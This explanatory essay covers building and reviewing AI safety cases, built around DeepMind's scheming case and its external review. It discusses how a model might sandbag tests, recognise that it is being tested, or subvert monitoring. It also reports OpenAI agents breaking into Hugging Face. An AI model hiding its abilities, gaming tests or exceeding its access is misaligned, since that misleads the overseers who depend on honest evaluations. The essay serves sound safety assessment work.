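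Only two of the eight claims are supported, and both report test results. "Supported" doesn't mean certain, and how much confidence the results justify is a separate question. But someone who wants to improve the case can see from the table that the other six claims need support. Running the same tests again would strengthen only the two that already have the most.

### Recording the doubts

The last step is to attach each defeater to the claim it threatens and record its state. A defeater is *open* if nobody has dealt with it. It is *answered* if new evidence, or a change to the system or the claim, has removed it. It is *accepted* if a named person with the authority to do so has agreed to leave it unresolved and written down why.

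DeepMind was frank about its doubts. Of the defeaters that Barrett and colleagues list, they credit ten to DeepMind itself. Five concern the comparison with employees:

- A model might have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code too complex for people to understand, and so do harm without needing much stealth.
- It might act faster than people can follow.
- It might have more opportunities than a person to do harm, and so need less stealth on each occasion.
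- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of staff, especially if people have to review large volumes of AI-written code.
- Commercial pressure might stop the developer from overseeing the model as strictly as it oversees people.

The other five entries concern the tests. Each set might be too hard or too specific to show what a model could do in real work. The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, and DeepMind advises taking them "with a pinch of salt". The last two entries cover the possibility, for each set, that the low scores understate the model's ability, either because it was sandbagging or because better surrounding software might get more out of it later.

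DeepMind calls these doubts important but still expects the case to hold in the near future. It doesn't estimate how much risk they leave or explain why that risk is acceptable, so a reader can't tell whether it has accepted the risk or considers the doubts unresolved. It also doesn't say which of them would invalidate the case if correct.

Because the case has two branches, a reader can work out which doubts would defeat it. Seven of the ten doubts threaten only the stealth branch: the five about employees, the one about the human scores and the one about how specific the stealth tests are. Even if all seven are right, the awareness branch still supports the case. Likewise, if the awareness tests are too specific, the stealth branch still supports it. The case fails if that doubt and any serious one about stealth are both right. It also fails if the model held back on both sets of tests,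 since that alone would remove the evidence from both branches.

A decision-maker with an hour to review the case should therefore spend it on sandbagging and the awareness tests, which together make up only three of the ten entries. In a plain list, the noisy human scores look just as important. The writer can prevent this by noting how serious each doubt is, for example "fatal alone", "fatal if the awareness tests are also too specific" or "weakens the case only slightly".

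### Building confidence by removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds the case around these doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The writer lists the reasons a claim might be wrong and looks for evidence that removes them one by one, rather than collecting results that agree with the claim. Confidence in the claim grows as fewer doubts remain.

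The method separates doubts about the claim, the evidence, and the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, someone might claim that a treehouse railing will hold a child, and offer as evidence that an adult threw a shoulder against it. The claim may be false because the wood is rotten at one end. The evidence may be weak because the adult didn't push very hard. The claim also may not follow from the evidence, since a railing that survives one shove may still work loose after a summer of leaning.

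An adult testing a railing could shove the same spot a hundred times, and the railing could hold every time, without settling whether one end is rotten. One shove at that end would do more to settle it. The method's advantage for a partial case is that it directs the next piece of work towards a doubt that is still open.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number listed, such as eight out of ten, which is not a probability. If DeepMind answered eight of its ten doubts but not the two about low scores, the whole case could still fail simply because the model had held back. A writer can also raise the fraction by listing trivial doubts that are easy to remove, and the fraction leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of.

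Answering one doubt often exposes a narrower one. DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging on Gemini 3 Pro, and staff read transcripts from the misalignment tests. In several, the model recognised that it was in an artificial setting. In an easier version of the settings-file test, it wrote, "This is likely a test." Staff found no transcripts in which it appeared to hold back. That is some evidence against sandbagging, but it depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting how it chose what to do. DeepMind thinks the model had little pressure to disguise its reasoning because, with minor exceptions and apart from penalties for length, DeepMind didn't reward or punish it for what it wrote there.

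A writer could now replace "the model may have held back" with "the model may have held back without any sign in its written reasoning". The new doubt is narrower and suggests a different experiment. The original entry should stay in the record, marked with the model it applied to and the evidence against it, because the same doubt will arise again with the next model.

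## Judging how much confidence a partial argument supports

Readers of a safety case must still decide how much to believe it, even when its doubts are written down. The hypothetical board from earlier thought there was a 2% chance that its new model was dangerous. Its staff now produce a much fuller safety case and conclude that the chance is 1 in 10,000. Reviewers find no mistake in the argument and are 95% confident that it is sound. The board has to combine the staff's estimate and the reviewers' confidence into a single probability that the model is dangerous.

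### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation's argument is sound. The total risk also includes what happens if it is not:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here X means that the model is dangerous and A means that the argument is sound. The first part is 0.0001 × 0.95, or 0.000095. For the second, the board needs a fallback risk, the chance of danger if the argument is unsound. One reasonable choice is the 2% risk it assumed before it had an argument. That makes the second part 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the staff's figure.

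More than 90% of this total comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the staff ran more tests and cut their own figure to zero, the total would still be 0.1%.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, as with the mislabelled sandbags, so the fallback risk is not 100%. The right figure depends on how the argument fails. If the model hid its abilities during testing, a fallback risk of 2% is too low, because a model that does that is more likely to be dangerous.

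When the claimed risk is tiny, doubt about the argument raises the overall estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, extra uncertainty might just as well lower the estimate as raise it. If the claimed risk were already 10%, allowing for a small chance of a mistake would barely change it.

The 95% also has to be estimated. Ord and colleagues suggest starting from how often careful work turns out to be wrong. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is higher.

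Their most telling example is a 1999 study of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists calculated that the collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a particle that would destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the conclusion held, but until then people had relied on a flawed argument for it.

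To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. In DeepMind's scheming case, the theory is that severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness. The model is the assumption that the tests represent real work, and the calculation is the scoring. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the tests if the theory is right, and 99% confident in the scores. Multiplying these gives a 71% chance that the argument is sound. A reviewer who checked only the scores could easily have put that chance at 99%.

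### Assuming the worst

Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues have a more conservative rule. If x is the doubt about a claim and y is the claimed probability of failure, the overall probability of failure is at most x + y − xy. The claim is right with probability 1 − x, and failure then has probability y. If the claim is wrong, they assume failure is certain. The total is y(1 − x) + x, which equals x + y − xy. For the board, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001, so the answer is about 5%.

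Bloomfield (2024) sets out a general version of the calculation in slides that draw on nuclear safety software. It includes a separate input for the worst failure rate if the original judgement is wrong. With the other inputs unchanged, setting this rate to 100% gives the board a result of 5%, while setting it to 2% gives 0.11%.

The gap matters because one answer is below about 0.4%, where the board would release the model without safeguards, and the other is above 3.5%, where it would delay. The 5% answer is also strange because it is higher than the 2% the board believed before reading the safety case, even though the case contained no bad news.

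This happens because 5% is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Given the board's doubt, the risk could be that high if the board knew nothing about what would happen when the argument failed, but usually it knows something. If very similar models have been in wide use for a year without serious harm, the board can defend a fallback risk well below 100%, though it does have to defend it. For the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine, Ord and colleagues assumed for illustration that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

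### How strong the evidence has to be

A reader can also work backwards from the risk they would accept to the evidence they need. Greenblatt used this kind of calculation to estimate that getting from a 3% chance of scheming down to 0.25% takes evidence of about 13 to 1.

A 3% chance of scheming is odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.0309, and a 0.25% chance is odds of 0.25 to 99.75, or about 0.0025. Dividing the first by the second gives about 12.3. To lower the chance from 3% to 0.25%, the new evidence must therefore be at least about 12.3 times as probable if the system is not scheming as it is if the system is scheming, or 13 times when rounded up to a whole number.

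To check this, imagine 10,000 such systems, of which 300 are scheming. All 9,700 others pass a new test, but only 1 in 13 of the schemers, or about 23, do. About 0.24% of the 9,723 systems that pass are scheming.

The strength of evidence needed depends heavily on the reader's starting estimate and on the target. To reach the same target, a reader who starts at 10% needs evidence of about 44 to 1, while one who starts at 1% needs only 4 to 1. Getting from 3% to 1% takes only about 3 to 1. But Greenblatt sees a 25% chance that a company could not get even a fourfold improvement from control measures without becoming uncompetitive.

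Readers start with different estimates of the risk, so a writer should report the strength of the evidence separately from their own conclusion (e.g. "a scheming model would pass this test about a quarter of the time"). Readers can then use it to update their own estimates.

### When separate arguments multiply

Two modest tests could together provide evidence stronger than 13 to 1 against scheming. Suppose each test catches three-quarters of scheming models and never flags any others, so that passing it is evidence of 4 to 1. If the tests miss schemers independently, only one in sixteen schemers passes both, so passing both is evidence of 16 to 1 and would lower a 3% chance of scheming to 0.19%.

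But a model may pass the first test by recognising that it is a test, in which case it will probably recognise the second too. If the same quarter of schemers passes both, the second test adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1 and the chance of scheming stays at 0.77%.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using Fréchet bounds unless someone has shown that the failures are independent. If two safeguards fail with probabilities a and b, the chance that both fail is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For these tests the range is 0 to 25%, so a writer who can't show that the errors are independent can safely claim only 4 to 1.

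More tests of the same kind may not justify more confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found in *Too good to be true* that even a small chance of a systemic failure, which affects all the measurements together, makes high confidence very hard to reach. Past a certain point, additional results that all agree can even lower confidence. If one scheming model in ten can recognise every test, at least a tenth of schemers will pass however many tests the developer runs. Passing them all can then never be stronger than 10 to 1 evidence that a model isn't scheming, which isn't enough for Greenblatt's target.

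Combining arguments supports more confidence when their weaknesses differ. Physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes first argued that any black holes would decay immediately. They then argued that any that did last would keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have been just as dangerous to the Earth. Finally, they argued that if both points were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the ways the earlier ones could fail, and Ord and colleagues judge the combination much stronger than any one alone.

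DeepMind's two branches are less independent, because sandbagging would defeat both. If each branch had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail could be as high as 10%, rather than the 1% it would be if they failed independently.

### Putting numbers on a whole safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a team from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact tried to calculate confidence in an AI safety case from its parts. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby.

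Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain the method's strict order in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Assessors first check that the argument is sound, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one, and that there is enough evidence to accept each of the lowest claims. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and must either answer each one or accept it as a doubt too small to change the decision. They calculate confidence only after that, because a calculation can't reveal a missing claim. For example, a parent who was 99% sure of a treehouse's trunk, platform and railing would calculate a high score even if the treehouse had no safe ladder.

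In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say assessors should resolve open defeaters and unfinished parts before they calculate confidence. While a defeater is open, the claim it threatens counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. An incomplete case therefore gets no overall confidence figure, although assessors can still calculate figures for its finished branches.

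The Arcadia team expanded part of a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In the expanded version, the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It would need one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. Each step has some evidence and an assumption about why that evidence applies. A further assumption is that the steps follow each other without delay, which makes seven elements in all.

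The team gave these elements invented confidence levels of 60% to 90%. Multiplying them, which is right if the elements are independent, gave 17% confidence that the developer would meet the seven-day limit. A more cautious method, which doesn't assume independence, adds up the doubts. These came to 150%, so confidence was zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. It would be hard to be that sure of one of them, that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day.

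Someone has to supply the starting figures for the lowest claims. The team tried a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, playing 40 expert roles. The copies gave probabilities, saw a summary of each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The team found that the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. The panel then rated seven of the template's eight defeaters as 62–73% likely to hold, and the eighth, about scheming, as 19% likely. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

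Both ways of combining the figures also give a lower result when an argument is more detailed. If a parent is 95% sure that the railing is sound, then splits that claim into one about the posts and one about the rail, each at 95%, the result drops to about 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are always very low and take little account of how the argument works. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several supports. For example, two tests that look for the same fault in different ways can together justify more confidence than either does alone.

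The Arcadia team's scores therefore provide little evidence about AI safety cases in general. But the seven-day claim does depend on every step working, so it still requires very high confidence in each one.

### Whether to use numbers at all

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined published methods for calculating confidence and found counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible results. Their proponents had mostly illustrated the methods with examples and not tested them in experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method avoids the counterexamples. That is a good sign, but it is the designers' own assessment, and avoiding known counterexamples is not the validation Graydon and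 Holloway asked for.

Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods too. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom thirteen viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce a body of written evidence to a single number. The practitioner with the positive view had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other, and had found experts' estimates useful. In *Certus* (2025), Diemert and Weber propose a compromise in which assessors use deliberately vague terms and a program combines them by rules that anyone can inspect. Barrett and colleagues graded DeepMind's scheming case in words when they reviewed it in 2026.

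Critics who argue for numbers think developers get off too easily when they describe risk only in words. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the risk policies of five AI companies as they stood in early 2025 and found that none called for estimating probabilities. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason to report a wide range of possible risk, not to leave the risk out. They want each company to publish estimates for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of, and to show that continuing is justified given the total. They describe having outsiders dispute the numbers as "the whole point".

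Some advocates of numerical risk estimates expect honest figures to make continued development look reckless, so they are not neutral about what the figures would be. But their argument for using numbers doesn't depend on that expectation. A company that writes "very unlikely" can mean 5% or one in a million, so a critic can't show that it is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention one disaster involving a verbal estimate and another involving numerical ones. Different readings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty.

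The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Graydon and Holloway object to using a calculated score as grounds for approving a system, while Collman and colleagues want estimates that people can challenge. A developer can satisfy both by publishing the figure for each claim with its reasons and not using the total as a pass mark. But a board may still treat the total as one. Bloomfield warns against bargaining over a single dimension, and he and Rushby argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence.

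### What a weak case can support

Rough figures are often good enough to rank options. Suppose the board's staff have time either to improve the model, halving the risk they claim, or to halve the doubt about their argument. The board is unsure whether its fallback risk should be 2% or 10%.

| Option | Total risk, 2% fallback | Total risk, 10% fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0.11% | 0.51% |
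| Halve the claimed risk | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Halve the doubt about the argument | 0.06% | 0.26% |

Working on the argument is the better option under either fallback, so the staff can choose it without deciding which fallback is right. Rankings are less trustworthy when the arguments are structured differently. If an assessor multiplies the confidence levels of the individual claims, a careful case with forty claims can score below a careless one with five.

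Numerical estimates can also show which claim to work on first. In the seven-day example, the Arcadia team estimated that answering the main doubt about detecting attacks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about whether executives would shut the system down would raise it only to 20%. Detection also ranks first in the team's full priority score, which includes how likely each doubt is to be right and how much work it would take to investigate. None of these percentages is reliable alone, but the order would change only if the estimates were badly wrong.

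A weak case can also support a range of risk estimates. If the reviewers' confidence in the argument is between 80% and 95%, and the fallback risk is between 2% and 10%, the total risk is between 0.11% and 2%. The whole range is below 3.5%, so releasing the model with safeguards is better than delaying. But the risk could be above or below 0.4%, so the range doesn't justify dropping the safeguards. A board given only the lower end of the range wouldn't know that the risk could exceed 0.4%.

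A weak case can't establish that a risk is very low, and few arguments about a new technology deserve the confidence that would require. For the board to accept a total risk of 1 in 10,000 with a 2% fallback, its doubt about the argument would have to be below 0.5%, even if the claimed risk were zero. Under the conservative rule, it would have to be below 0.01%.

Testing can't easily make up for the missing parts of a safety argument. A developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, according to the formula in *R-BED*. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Aircraft makers must meet a far stricter standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to establish by testing a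 single system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that certification is possible because engineers understand the design almost completely, which gives them strong grounds for confidence before testing begins. Developers of frontier AI don't understand their models nearly that well, so they can conclude much less from the same number of tests without a failure.

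## Getting outsiders to test the case

The board was 95% confident in its safety case because reviewers had found no mistake in the argument. The strength of that evidence depends on who the reviewers were and what they saw. People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and their employer may lose money if it doesn't. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they know less about the system, and the developer decides how much they can find out.

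Barrett and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's scheming case with almost no help from the company. The closest earlier work they know of is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. Barrett's team says one difference is how little contact it had with the developer. In 2026 METR and other groups also began working inside OpenAI, on terms they negotiated with the company.

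### Reviewing DeepMind's case from outside

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, in total roughly four months' work for one person. Some had never worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

The reviewers read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing it, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others'. Together, these first lists contained many of the problems the rest of the review explored, and the reviewers could see at once that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more problems. The review never fully explored a few of these early doubts. For example, DeepMind considers whether the model can scheme but not whether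 it is inclined to, and it treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks. It also calls its argument an inability argument, although the argument relies partly on people overseeing the model.

The reviewers then listed fourteen purposes DeepMind might have had for the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They could not tell whether it had informed a deployment decision, so they judged it as though it had, which makes some of their criticisms harsher than the paper may deserve. If DeepMind meant the paper as research, it did not have to include a numerical risk target or a full list of hazards. The objections to its reasoning about what a model needs in order to cause harm apply either way.

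DeepMind had not described the system it was making claims about, so the reviewers wrote their own description. They divided the system into eleven parts, including the language model, the software that runs it, its memory and tools, the monitors, and the people who assign its work or can stop it. By their account, DeepMind's tests cover only the language model. This matters most for situational awareness, because a model with little information about its setting during a test may get much more in real use from its instructions, its memory and the documents it retrieves.

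They also worked out independently how a model used inside the company could lead to severe harm, to compare their answers with DeepMind's claim that such harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. Some of the routes they found lead directly to harm, while in others the company's safeguards first weaken and a later model takes advantage. The safeguards can weaken without a misaligned model, because staff might hand over more and more work to a reliable one until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice when something goes wrong. An argument about scheming doesn't cover this route, even though the top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram is broad enough to include it.

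### Accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind's stealth branch assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case, but staff had access to a channel through which one change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

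CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents show that a harmful change can get past the checks, but because they were accidents, they don't show how often a deliberate one would. That rate matters because a saboteur who expected to need fifty attempts would have to avoid being caught during the first forty-nine.

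Even so, one example refutes "cannot". DeepMind could repair the claim by restricting it to deliberate harm or changing "cannot" to "rarely do", but it would then need evidence about how often sabotage succeeds.

These examples don't refute the awareness branch, but the reviewers found a weakness there too. DeepMind cites two earlier works for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read the cited literature and concluded that it supports a weaker claim: that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. It doesn't show that "basic" awareness is the right minimum.

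None of these findings required access to DeepMind's systems. Anyone with access to a library and some knowledge of industrial accidents could have made them, including DeepMind's own staff before publication.

### Grading the test results

For each claim about the tests, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind's results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tests measure the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether doing badly there means it would also do badly in real use.

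The outside reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably match the best humans at stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and that current models don't reliably show the particular kinds of situational awareness those tasks measure. They found only weak support for the claims that matter to a deployment decision, that the model would lack these abilities in use.

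The grades were in words because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two graders found that grading made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. A review team with little time could skip this step.

### Writing counter-cases

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a system is not safe enough or that nobody has shown it is safe enough.

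In the first, they argue that DeepMind's tests can't establish that the model lacks stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind has not ruled out sandbagging, the awareness tests are narrow, and the stealth tests are less independent of each other than their number suggests. In the second, they build on DeepMind's own doubts about human oversight. DeepMind doesn't say what its oversight consists of, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. The people checking them get tired, run short of time and come to trust the model.

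The third counter-case is that deploying a system capable of severe harm requires evidence about how the company built it and how the company is run, not just product tests. Such evidence is required in aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

A counter-case shows how defeaters could combine to defeat a safety case, which a list leaves the reader to work out. It can also raise an objection that doesn't correspond to any claim in the diagram. DeepMind's diagram, for example, has no claim about the company's own processes, so a reviewer checking it claim by claim would have had nowhere to raise the third counter-case.

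### The objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York extend this criticism to most published work on safety cases for AI alignment. They say that this work mostly treats a safety case as a justification that developers write after finishing a model. In established safety engineering, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Testing an engine against bird strikes is one step among many. The AI literature, they say, instead presents a model as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong.

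They give several examples of this departure. One influential framework covers only deployment decisions. Another paper proposes a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which they think overlooks how the stages affect each other. It also implies that evidence about a developer's culture matters only for less capable systems, but they suggest the opposite may be true. They also object to the proposal to write a "risk case" alongside the safety case. The inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and the UK's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. This objection applies less to the counter-cases written by Barrett and colleagues, because these respond to a safety case rather than replace it.

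Advocates often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers leave out most of what those industries do, the industries' record is no longer evidence that the AI version will work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* still favours safety cases, provided that they are based on a proper assessment of hazards and risks throughout development.

Engineers know a great deal about how a change to an aircraft engine affects its chance of failure, but AI developers know much less about how a change in training affects a model's chance of scheming. A complete record of training decisions would therefore support less confidence in a model than the equivalent record does in an engine. It could still show things that tests of the finished model can't, such as whether training rewarded the model for deceiving people. Outsiders can usually see that record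 only if the developer gives them access.

### Working inside OpenAI

Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the access of an employee. Until recently, Apollo says, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while only the developer's staff are using the model. Others depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo thinks testing the final version could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

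Access is of limited use to outside researchers if they don't have enough time. Three outside researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

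METR and Redwood Research also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers were not free to disclose what it removed.

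In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six technology companies.

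Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out these claims in October as necessary for developing frontier AI safely. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and that anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice it.

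METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and see some of the company's safety case documents. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to a review.

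The agreements differ in what the assessors can tell the public. The table compares the summer pilot with the two November agreements whose terms are clearest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's conditions at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details that TechCrunch reported.

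| | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Employees the assessors can question | Some technical staff | Staff OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI approves |
| What they can't publish | Anything beyond a broad summary | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Confidential evidence, and any result about a model used only inside OpenAI |
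| Can they say that OpenAI's restrictions affected the report? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows an improvement. A reader of the summer summary couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to that committee.

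The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will learn little from Transluce about the models where those risks arise.

### Whether the access is enough

Critics say these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two of the groups can talk to employees. Unplanned conversations matter because staff can point out what reviewers have overlooked. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

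According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. The researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones, which makes similar criticisms, is suing it. But the central complaint doesn't depend on trusting the researchers or Mother Jones, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

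OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Companies also worry that outsiders who work among their staff will carry secrets to rivals, so even a developer with nothing to hide would impose some restrictions.

Narrow access makes a reassuring report less informative. Take an invented example in which a board thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous. A broad review would find a serious problem in 90% of dangerous models and a narrow one in only 30%, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If the broad review finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 0.2%. If the narrow one finds nothing, it falls only to about 1.4%. The board from the earlier example would drop its safeguards if the chance of danger were below about 0.4%,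 so only the broad review could persuade it to do so. A serious problem would be equally alarming whichever review found it.

OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. thezvi also points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. DeepMind's case shows why that matters. DeepMind assumed that it would oversee its model at least as closely as it oversees staff, which nobody can confirm by testing the model. Reviewers would have to watch how people check the model's work and ask them what they skip when they are busy.

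Transluce's staff start work in early December 2026, so it will be some time before anyone can judge that agreement by its findings.

### What to give a reviewer

Barrett and colleagues spent much of their four person-months supplying things that a developer should already have.

| What DeepMind's published case lacked | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|
| A threshold for severe harm | Chose one based on a New York law and UK government guidance |
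| A description of the whole system | Built one with eleven parts |
| A full analysis of how harm could arise | Brainstormed routes to harm and worked out four |
| A judgement of how rigorous the case had to be | Made their own estimate, drawing on a scale from the car industry |
| Reasons for accepting the remaining doubts | Assumed DeepMind had accepted them, but couldn't assess whether it should have |

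A developer should give reviewers everything in the left-hand column, along with the purpose of the case and the conditions under which it expires, but not all at once. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's opinion, and suggest that they judge the remaining risk in the same way. A developer could therefore provide the argument and the description of the system on the first day, and its own list of weak points after the reviewers have written theirs.

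If evidence has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. A reviewer who reads "We have a secret test of the monitor, and the third claim depends on it" knows what to ask for, but would learn very little from "We have further evidence that the monitor works."

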